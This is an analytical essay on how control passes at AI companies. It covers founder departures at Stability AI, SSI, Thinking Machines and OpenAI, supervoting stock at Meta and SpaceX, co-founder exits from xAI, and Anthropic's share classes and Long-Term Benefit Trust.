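Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, resigned as its chief executive and director on 23 March 2024, four days after Microsoft's announcement about Inflection. The London company was famous for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It had no permanent successor ready, so two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, took over as interim co-chief executives.

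Mostaque wrote that his shares carried a majority of the votes and gave him control of the board. On paper, then, nobody could dismiss him. He said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI, because too much power over the technology was becoming concentrated in a few companies.

Emad Mostaque's position at Stability AI had been getting worse for months before he resigned. Coatue, one of the main investors, had called for his resignation in 2023. Several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion quit shortly before he did, and the company was running out of money because it spent far more than it earned. None of this proves that he would have stayed in better times, but even a founder who controls the votes still needs money from outside investors.

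In June 2024 a group of investors led by Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, put about $80 million into Stability AI. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. Suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of the company's debts, mostly for computing. Stability AI has since concentrated on tools for film, music and advertising, and in 2025 it signed partnerships with Warner Music, Universal Music and the games company Electronic Arts.

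Robin Rombach and other creators of Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. By the end of 2025, investors valued it at $3.25 billion, more than three times Stability AI's peak valuation. Mostaque's votes had given him control of Stability AI, but its most valuable people were still free to leave and start another company.

### Two companies that kept their research leaders

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple. Gross was chief executive. In the first half of 2025, Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, and Meta then recruited Gross.

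In a message to staff and investors on 3 July 2025, published by SSI (2025), Sutskever wrote that Gross's time there "has been winding down" and had ended on 29 June. Levy became president. Sutskever became chief executive and wrote that "the technical team continues to report to me". From the outside, the departure looked very orderly, because insiders apparently had some warning, the successor had been there from the start, and the researchers kept the same boss.

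Investors had backed SSI mainly because of Sutskever, so Gross held little of the real authority when he left as chief executive. His investment firm, NFDG, had also invested in SSI, so he still had a reason to want the company to do well.

SSI kept growing. It still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when Nvidia made an investment that SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Other reports put Nvidia's planned investment at $5 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near.

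Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders. Mira Murati founded the company in February 2025, five months after leaving OpenAI, and in July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October. Two more co-founders, Luke Metz and chief technology officer Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI on 14 January 2026, along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that Weng, also a co-founder, rejoined OpenAI in July 2026 after months of illness.

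The two companies disagree about Zoph's exit. Murati announced that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with him and named Soumith Chintala as his successor. Within about an hour, Fidji Simo announced that OpenAI was hiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, and said the move had been under way for several weeks. People close to Thinking Machines told reporters that the company had dismissed Zoph over misconduct. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had dismissed him on the Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

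Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a complaint against someone who is also planning to leave, and may act on it when it learns of the plan. No public evidence settles whether there was misconduct. Simo's remark about several weeks suggests that OpenAI was already recruiting before the dismissal, so the dismissal probably did not cause the move, though it may have affected the timing. Both companies also had reasons to want their own version believed. Thinking Machines had to reassure investors that it had not simply lost its chief technology officer to a rival, and OpenAI had to defend hiring him.

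Murati's own post was never in danger. She has a deciding vote on the board, and the founders' shares carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones. These rights protect a chief executive from being outvoted, but they do nothing to keep colleagues from leaving. (At xAI, too, co-founders left while Musk's control stayed intact.)

Thinking Machines nevertheless did better in 2026 than the January headlines suggested. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, stayed as chief scientist. Nvidia invested in March and agreed to supply a large amount of computing capacity. In July Thinking Machines released Inkling, then the most powerful model from outside China whose weights anyone could download. Smaller versions followed, the latest in November. About 100 people work at the company. Losing four co-founders in ten months must have hurt it, but it is hard to say how much, since nobody knows how good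 its models would have been if the co-founders had stayed.

### The dispute that produced Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Roughly a dozen colleagues followed over the next few months, including his sister Daniela Amodei and several people who had worked on the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. Mira Murati took on responsibility for research at OpenAI.

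In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that the company supported the move.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the group had left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to develop AI carefully and honestly, and whether the organisation's leaders could be trusted to do so. He denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment or an objection to selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3 himself. He thought it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when one could leave with trusted colleagues and pursue one's own.

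Other evidence makes the dispute look more personal. In memos seen by the New Yorker's reporters, Amodei accused Altman of deception. In a 2023 memo that lawyers questioned him about in his deposition, Sutskever faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman dismissed. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Amodei asked for. But it would not be surprising if a disagreement about safety had turned into one about who should be in charge, since people who distrust how their leaders handle a dangerous technology will usually want someone else to handle it.

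As far as anyone has documented, the group did not try to remove Altman. They left rather than staying to complain or press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and warned that exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to go. OpenAI's case fits this fairly well. When its directors tried to dismiss Altman three years later, some of the senior people most likely to have supported them were running a competitor, and the directors called them about a merger.

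The split seems to have ended the immediate dispute without much harm to either side. OpenAI kept GPT-3, its contract with Microsoft and most of its staff, and released ChatGPT two years later. Anthropic became one of its main rivals and filed for its own stock market listing in 2026. It is less clear that the split was good for safety. Two developers that disagree can each try their own approach, but competition gives both a reason to hurry.

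Put side by side, the six cases look like this.

| Company | Who started it | Notice and successor | Staff who followed | What investors received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Amodei and colleagues | Announced before the new company existed; existing managers took over | About a dozen | Nothing |
| Inflection, 2024 | Microsoft and the founders | No public notice; new chief executive the same day | Most of 70 | Reportedly their money back, and more for some |
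| Stability AI, 2024 | Mostaque, after pressure from an investor | No public notice; interim chiefs, then a permanent one after three months | Key researchers had already left | Nothing |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Google and the founders | No public notice; interim chief at once, permanent one after ten months | About 30 | A buyout at a \$2.5 billion valuation |
| SSI, 2025 | Meta and Gross | Some notice inside the company; a co-founder took over | No group known | Nothing |
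| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025–26 | Meta, OpenAI and the people who left; Zoph's exit is disputed | Zoph's successor named the same day; Murati stayed | At least one researcher with Zoph and Metz | Nothing |

Investors got money only in the two licence-and-hire deals. Elsewhere they kept their shares and hoped.

### Why leaving is such a strong threat

Few people have trained a frontier model, and much of what they know is hard to write down. A rival that hires them can save months because they know which experiments failed, what an early sign of trouble looks like, and whom to ask when a training run goes wrong.

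The deals give a rough idea of what AI talent is worth. Microsoft's $650 million comes to at least $9 million for each person it hired from Inflection. Dividing Character.AI's $2.5 billion valuation by the 32 or so people who went to Google gives nearly $80 million each. The second figure is certainly too high as a price for talent, because investors were also selling their interest in a product with millions of users. Even so, companies would have no reason to pay this much if an ordinary recruiter could find equally good people.

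Competitors also bid for individuals. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Tulloch a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. Start-ups normally discourage departures by giving employees shares that they earn over several years and lose if they leave early, but this works poorly when a rival is willing to replace whatever the employee gives up.

California law also makes it easier to leave an AI developer for a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly every contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, including a promise not to join a competitor. Since 2024 the law has covered agreements signed in other states too. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore resign from one developer and start at another the next day.

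An exception allows people who sell a business to give the buyer an enforceable promise not to compete. A founder who sells their shares in an ordinary acquisition can therefore be barred from competing in a way that a hired employee cannot. Inflection's founders left without selling the company, so Microsoft may have had less power to stop them from leaving again to start a competitor.

In England, courts will enforce a non-compete agreement if it is reasonable. Google DeepMind has reportedly used such agreements to keep some of its British researchers from joining rivals for up to a year, which is a long time in AI. Under such contracts, a threat by the whole staff to move to a competitor within days, like the one at OpenAI, would carry less weight.

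A trusted founder can persuade a start-up's staff to leave together, and so can a large company that offers them all jobs. Microsoft made such an offer to OpenAI's staff, and four months later it hired most of Inflection's staff.

### What the leavers cannot take

Trade secret law still applies in California, so a departing researcher can use their general skills but cannot take files or confidential methods. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim that a former engineer had brought Waymo's secrets to Uber. The line between general skill and trade secrets is often unclear, which may be one reason Microsoft paid Inflection for a promise not to sue.

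The start-up keeps the model weights, so departing founders must either license them or train a comparable model from scratch. This gives the start-up's board bargaining power, but only for a short time. Inflection announced the model Inflection-2.5 less than two weeks before Suleyman left, and several competitors' models had surpassed it within months.

The value of the computing contracts depends on who is left to use them. Sutskever could tell SSI's staff "we have the compute" because he still had the researchers. At Stability AI, a similar commitment had become a debt the company could not pay. A developer that loses its best people shortly after signing a large contract may wish it could get out of the contract.

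When founders leave, customers mostly stay with the product, at least for a while. Character.AI could keep its service running because its users wanted to talk to its characters and had little reason to care who had designed the model. Inflection had a harder time because Pi had few paying users and the new management wanted a different kind of customer. OpenAI in 2023 was somewhere in between. Its customers who contacted Anthropic were probably worried that the service would stop, and most of them might well have stayed if it had kept working.

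Downloadable models have made it easier to carry on after a loss of expertise. Character.AI stopped training its own models and used other developers' models instead. Thinking Machines based Inkling's design partly on DeepSeek-V3 and used another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of its training data. A board whose research team has left can therefore rebuild a respectable product faster than it could have in 2020. But it would be starting from models everyone else can download, which is of limited help if investors are funding the company to be ahead of its competitors.

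## What happens where one owner holds the votes?

Emad Mostaque held most of the votes at Stability AI but still left when money ran short. Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta also hold most of the votes, and their companies have far more money. Nobody can dismiss either of them, so a serious disagreement at the top ends when someone else leaves. Research heads under such an owner have very little formal protection. The owner's successor often remains unclear, and nobody can force a healthy owner to name one.

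### Votes and shares

Suppose a founder holds a fraction $s$ of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and other people hold the rest, with one vote each. The founder's part of the votes is

$$v = \frac{10s}{10s + (1-s)}$$

This passes one half when $s$ passes 1/11, so a founder can control such a company while owning a little over 9% of it.

Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists 343.8 million ten-vote shares and 2,189.9 million one-vote shares as of January 2025. The ten-vote shares make up 13.6% of the company and carry 61.1% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them, according to a shareholder resolution published in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He could sell about a third of them and keep his majority.

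Other shareholders have repeatedly objected to the unequal votes. One resolution, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to phase them out, ideally within seven years. In May 2026, a proposal on the share structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. The shares at the meeting carried about 5.18 billion votes, based on counts filed by Meta (2026), and Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of them. If he voted against the proposal, at least 78% of the other votes were in favour. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the other votes went against one director, John Elkann, who kept his seat.

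Musk owns much more of SpaceX than Zuckerberg does of Meta. The ownership table in SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, shows him with 84.4% of the votes after the listing, slightly above the filing's headline figure of 82.4%. The table counts options he could soon exercise and 1.3 billion shares he can vote but will keep only if he meets certain targets. He holds about 48% of all shares with these included and about 40% without them. The lower figure is close to the 42% that Fortune (2026) reported from an earlier filing.

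| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the shares | 13.6% | About 48% |
| Part of the votes | 61.1% | 84.4% |
| Smallest stake that would keep control of the board | About 9% | About 3% |

The last figure for SpaceX is so low because Musk needs only a majority of the Class B shares to control the board, whatever his share of the total vote. Class B shares elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote, and they keep this right as long as a single one exists, which CII objected to. Other people hold about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need just over 384 million of his own, or about 3% of the company, to keep choosing most of the board. He would need even fewer if they sold theirs, because Class B shares normally become ordinary shares when sold.

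### Who can remove Musk?

Under SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, Musk is to serve as chairman and chief executive "if willing". Removing him from either post or from the board requires a majority of the Class B votes, of which he holds more than 90%, as well as any required board approval. Changing this rule also requires a majority of the Class B votes.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who has long criticised such structures, called the provision "not common" and said boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The provision may make little practical difference, since a controlling shareholder can replace a board that dismisses him, though without it he would have to overrule the board in public.

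Musk can act against the directors much faster than they could against him. Class B holders may act in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, so he could replace most of the board by signing a written consent. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) allow the directors to dismiss any officer except Musk by a simple majority.

SpaceX also lets its other shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf only if they together hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Only a handful of institutions could hold so much of one company. Shareholders need a stake of the same size to put most proposals to a vote. SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors either, because stock exchange rules exempt companies that one person controls.

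### The departures from xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, and all eleven had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. The table lists when and why they left, according to Fortune (2026), AI Directory and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), and what some of them did next.

| Co-founder | Left | Reason given or next step |
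| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Later joined another AI start-up |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | None given |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | None known |
| Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang | Mid-March 2026 | None known |
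| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | None known |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | None known |

Other senior staff left. Mike Liberatore, the chief financial officer, left in the summer of 2025 after a few months and later joined OpenAI. Robert Keele, the general counsel, left at about the same time, saying he wanted to see more of his small children and that his worldview differed from Musk's.

Nobody has said publicly that the co-founders left because they could not remove Musk, and the evidence fits several other explanations. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and seven of the eleven left in the next eight weeks. By then their xAI shares had become shares in a company that was about to go public, so they had less financial reason to stay. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*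 cites press reports of tension over how well the models performed.

Some of the departures were probably Musk's decision. After Wu and Ba left, he reorganised the company into four areas (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026) and wrote that this had required "parting ways with some people". In March he said that xAI had not been "built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). At most start-ups, saying this would put the founder's own job at some risk, but at xAI it was his colleagues who risked losing theirs.

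OpenAI has also lost most of its co-founders, even though its board could dismiss its chief executive, so a removable leader doesn't guarantee that colleagues will stay. But xAI's losses were unusually fast and complete, and its voting structure helps to explain why disagreements ended in departures. A co-founder who thought Musk was running the company badly could try to persuade him, put up with it or resign. They had no board to which they could usefully take a memo like Ilya Sutskever's.

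The departures did not weaken Musk's control or stop SpaceX's listing in June, from which the company expected to raise at least $74 billion. By then xAI was a small part of a company with rockets, satellites and government contracts. A start-up that lost its whole founding team would normally struggle to raise money, but Musk could instead fold xAI into another of his companies.

An owner can change a company's legal purpose just as easily. xAI began in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not publicly announce the change. xAI's current owner, SpaceX, is an ordinary for-profit corporation whose charter allows any lawful business.

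### Research units inside a parent company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and at one point proposed a structure like those nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring and that DeepMind's leaders had informed their staff of the decision.

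DeepMind's founders had little legal leverage. Under Britain's Companies Act, a shareholder with most of the votes can remove a director by ordinary resolution, whatever the director's contract says, though the director may still claim compensation. Google's parent company held all the votes. DeepMind also depended on Google for money and computing power, and had made large losses for years.

The case of Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, ended much more quickly. He went on leave in August 2019 and announced in December that he was moving to a policy and product job at Google. The move looked voluntary until the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after staff complained that he bullied them, and that it had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Suleyman acknowledged that he had driven people too hard and apologised.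 There was no staff letter, no rival bid for the team and no doubt about who was in charge, since his co-founder Demis Hassabis was already chief executive. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and started Inflection.

Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang in the summer of 2025, shortly after paying about $14 billion for a 49% stake in his company, Scale AI. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013 and won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them in LeCun's old laboratory. In November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company.

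LeCun might have left Meta under any manager. He had argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was investing heavily in them. But the reorganisation decided whose approach would get the resources, and he had no formal way to contest it.

The talks over DeepMind's independence lasted years, but Google and Meta settled the positions of Suleyman and LeCun within months, and both businesses carried on. This is partly because the parent can replace what a departing leader takes away. It owns the data centres, pays the salaries and can promote someone from another team. Staff who follow a unit's head out give up shares in a large listed company, which they can sell at any time, so leaving would cost them money too.

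The head of a unit can still have a lot of authority. Google refused to make DeepMind independent in 2021, but two years later it merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. The merger gave him no more legal protection, but it made Google more dependent on him. Google could still dismiss him, but it would then have to persuade several thousand researchers to work for someone else while rivals tried to hire them.

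### Does the protection stay worthwhile?

Companies defend supervoting stock by arguing that it lets leaders plan for the long term. Meta's board gives this reason for opposing the shareholders' proposal in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and adds that its directors provide independent oversight. Eleven of the twelve directors qualify as independent under stock exchange rules, but Zuckerberg's votes alone are enough to elect all of them.

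Meta's spending on virtual reality and smart glasses is a good test of the argument. Reality Labs, the division that makes them, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. An ordinary board would probably have come under heavy pressure to cut this spending years ago. Nobody can tell from the voting structure itself whether it is protecting a farsighted plan or an expensive mistake, because that depends on whether the products eventually succeed.

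The same is true of safety. A leader who cannot be dismissed could delay a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, even if investors complained, or release it against the advice of his whole safety team.

Investors have mostly accepted the bargain. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns support the defence of such structures, but founders with the most promising companies are the ones who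 can insist on keeping control, so their control may have contributed little to the returns.

Three years is also a short time. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and his fellow legal scholar Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists. They argue that this becomes less likely as the business changes and the founder ages, while the founder's reasons for holding on do not fade. Suppose that giving up control would raise the company's value by $\Delta V$, and that control is worth $B$ to the founder personally, in status and the freedom to pursue favourite projects. A founder who owns a fraction $\alpha$ of the company gains by giving up control only if

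$$\alpha\,\Delta V > B$$

If control is worth \$20 billion to a founder who owns 13.6% of the company, he should refuse to give it up for any change that adds less than about \$147 billion to the company's value. With a 48% stake, the threshold falls to about \$42 billion. On this reasoning, Musk's larger stake makes him a less worrying controller than Zuckerberg, though that could change because SpaceX's charter would let him sell most of his shares.

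Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend a fixed-term sunset clause that only the other shareholders can extend. Research on company values broadly supports them. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but that this premium disappears as they mature. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose special votes last forever with those that have a sunset clause. The two groups had similar values at first, but seven or more years after listing, the companies without a sunset clause were worth markedly less.

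These are averages, and companies that agree to a sunset clause may be better run in other ways. Meta listed in 2012, so by these studies its structure should have become a burden some years ago, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. The studies are hard to apply to SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 but listed in 2026, because counting from the listing treats a 24-year-old company as new.

### If the owner dies or cannot work

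SpaceX warns investors that losing Musk through death or disability could seriously disrupt its management, and that it might not find a suitable replacement promptly. It has no life insurance on him. Under the charter, Class B shares keep their ten votes each after his death if they pass to his relatives, or to trusts and other bodies that meet certain conditions.

The most important trust is the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, which holds about 3.8 billion of the 5.6 billion Class B shares and has Musk as its trustee. A successor trustee could elect most of SpaceX's directors alone. The charter allows the successor to be a relative, a professional trustee or someone appointed by either. SpaceX's listing documents do not name a successor.

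Musk's heirs, however, would not inherit his full position. The rule against removing the founder applies to Musk by name, so a majority of the directors could dismiss the next chief executive, as they can any other officer. A trustee would choose those directors, whereas Musk chooses his own board. This might be an improvement if the trustee knew about rockets and AI.

A long illness would be harder to handle than a death. If Musk were too ill to work, the directors could not take away his title without a Class B vote, and he casts most of those votes. Trusts of this kind usually let a successor step in when the trustee becomes incapable, but someone has to decide when the trustee is incapable. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, could presumably run the company from day to day, since the bylaws give the president general supervision of the business. Her authority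 would be less certain if the family disagreed about Musk's condition.

Something similar happened at the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone, who was in his nineties and in failing health, controlled about 80% of its votes. In May 2016 he removed Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, from the trust that would control those votes after his death. Dauman went to court, claiming that Redstone was no longer competent and that his daughter Shari was manipulating him. Viacom's leadership depended on whether Redstone was competent until the two sides settled that August and Dauman left.

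Meta has published only part of a succession plan. Under its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the lead independent director would become interim chairman if Zuckerberg died or became incapacitated, but this does not settle who would replace him as chief executive. Before listing in 2012, the company, then called Facebook, told investors that on his death his shares would go to whomever he had designated. In 2024 it warned investors about his "combat sports, extreme sports, and recreational aviation", Fortune (2024) reported, and Zuckerberg replied online that high risk meant high reward.

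In 2016 Facebook proposed a partial sunset clause, under which Zuckerberg's special votes would have ended if he stopped leading the company. The clause was part of a plan to create a new class of stock without votes, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control. Shareholders sued over the new stock, and Facebook dropped the whole plan in 2017, including the sunset clause.

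The charters of some other founder-controlled companies turn the founder's special shares into ordinary ones when the founder dies or becomes permanently disabled. One charter defines disability as a condition that has lasted, or will probably last, at least a year. A doctor chosen jointly by the founder and the independent directors decides whether the founder meets that definition. If the founder is too ill to choose, a spouse takes the founder's place. With a rule like this at SpaceX, control would pass to the shareholders as a whole, and the directors would know within weeks whether they were free to appoint someone new.

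## How will control of Anthropic pass on from its founders?

Anthropic's seven co-founders share a majority of the shareholders' votes, so no single person controls the company the way Musk controls SpaceX or Zuckerberg controls Meta. The co-founders lose that majority when too few of them or their successors are left. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors and keeps that power after the founders have gone. On paper, the directors it elects can already dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the founders' departure would remove the trust's main rival for control.

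No contested handover has tested this design. Amodei has led Anthropic since he and his colleagues founded it after leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes of stock in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. It repeated almost the same terms three weeks later in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

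| Class | Who holds it | Financial value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
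| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Ordinary | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust appoints four directors, who make up most of the board, and the founders have no control over them. The founders hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder business, where the trust has no vote.

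Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also gave its own charitable fund 846.8 million Class N shares, which by his account make up about 5% of the total. The company therefore has about 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of them. (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's own stake at about 2%, slightly more than this implies.)

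A founder can give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still direct 50.1% of the general votes. The corresponding minimum stake is about 3% for Musk at SpaceX and 9% for Zuckerberg at Meta. At the price range in the November amendment, each Anthropic founder's remaining stake would be worth roughly \$350 million.

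The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning about when founders give up control suggests that this is worse for other investors, because a smaller stake gives the founders less to gain from giving it up. If control were worth \$20 billion to the seven founders as a group, they would gain by surrendering it only if that added more than \$1 trillion to the company's value. But this calculation counts only the money they keep. If they also care about the charities that receive the rest, their effective stake is still about 10%, and the threshold falls to \$200 billion.

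The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve new votes for the founders through a special class of shares. The data company Palantir has a similar class, which gives its three founders just under half the votes.

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Co-founder Ben Mann is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

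### What each group can block

A sale of the whole company would need the approval of both the trust's four directors and the founders. Under Delaware law, the board has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the four directors could block one. The founders could also block it by voting their Class F share against it. Most changes to the certificate of incorporation need the same two approvals.

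Neither the trust nor the founders can directly stop the release of a dangerous model by voting their special share. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would. The board could then give the chief executive an order and dismiss him if he refused.

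It is less clear when management has to bring such a decision to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, as saying that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its only two members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's memorandum with California, by contrast, states that the company's safety committee can halt a release.

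Employees have the least clearly defined role. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, even though they have no vote on ordinary business.

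### The trust's first three years

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries, and its trustees serve a stated aim, which here is the same public benefit as the company's. Under the original plan, the trust would elect more directors in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, and would elect a majority of the board within four years.

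Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The founders' influence on the membership has presumably faded, because only one of the first five trustees is left. Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND resigned within months, and Paul Christiano followed in April 2024 to work for the US government. The trust then had only three members for more than a year. (Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he has helped to oversee both companies.)

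Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee still serving and chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

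The trustees have experience running or advising large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Their experience may be adequate for judging whether a chief executive has been honest, but it seems less adequate for judging a claim that a new model is safe to train. They would depend on the company or outside experts to assess such a claim.

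The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to elect a majority of the board. According to outside readings of the charter, it could have done so from late 2024, but the directors it elected first formed a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, stepped down the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still vacant in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The trust had therefore held a majority for about five weeks in three years.

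Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. An empty seat therefore weakened the trust and also gave Amodei the deciding vote on most questions.

### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed what it called failsafe provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics call this a kill switch. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic gave no figure at the time, but the threshold has since been reported as 85% of the votes.

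The power to dissolve the trust does not seem to have been in the company's charter. loops found that the charter before the listing let Class T stock become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes agreed. loops inferred that the power must come from the trust agreement, which was unpublished in October. A voting agreement was also unpublished then. The trust appears to be a party to it, and it could conceivably limit whom the trust may appoint. loops thought the listing might make both documents public.

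Much depends on whether the founders' Class F votes count towards the supermajority. Suppose the threshold is a fraction $t$ of all general votes and the founders are in favour. The part of the Class A votes that they also need is

$$x = \frac{t - 0.501}{0.499}$$

With $t = 0.85$, $x$ is about 0.70, so the founders would need 70% of the Class A votes to overrule the trust. No one could overrule it against the founders' wishes, because they have 50.1% of the votes and 15% is enough to block. The override would then mainly let the founders overrule the trust when enough other shareholders agree with them.

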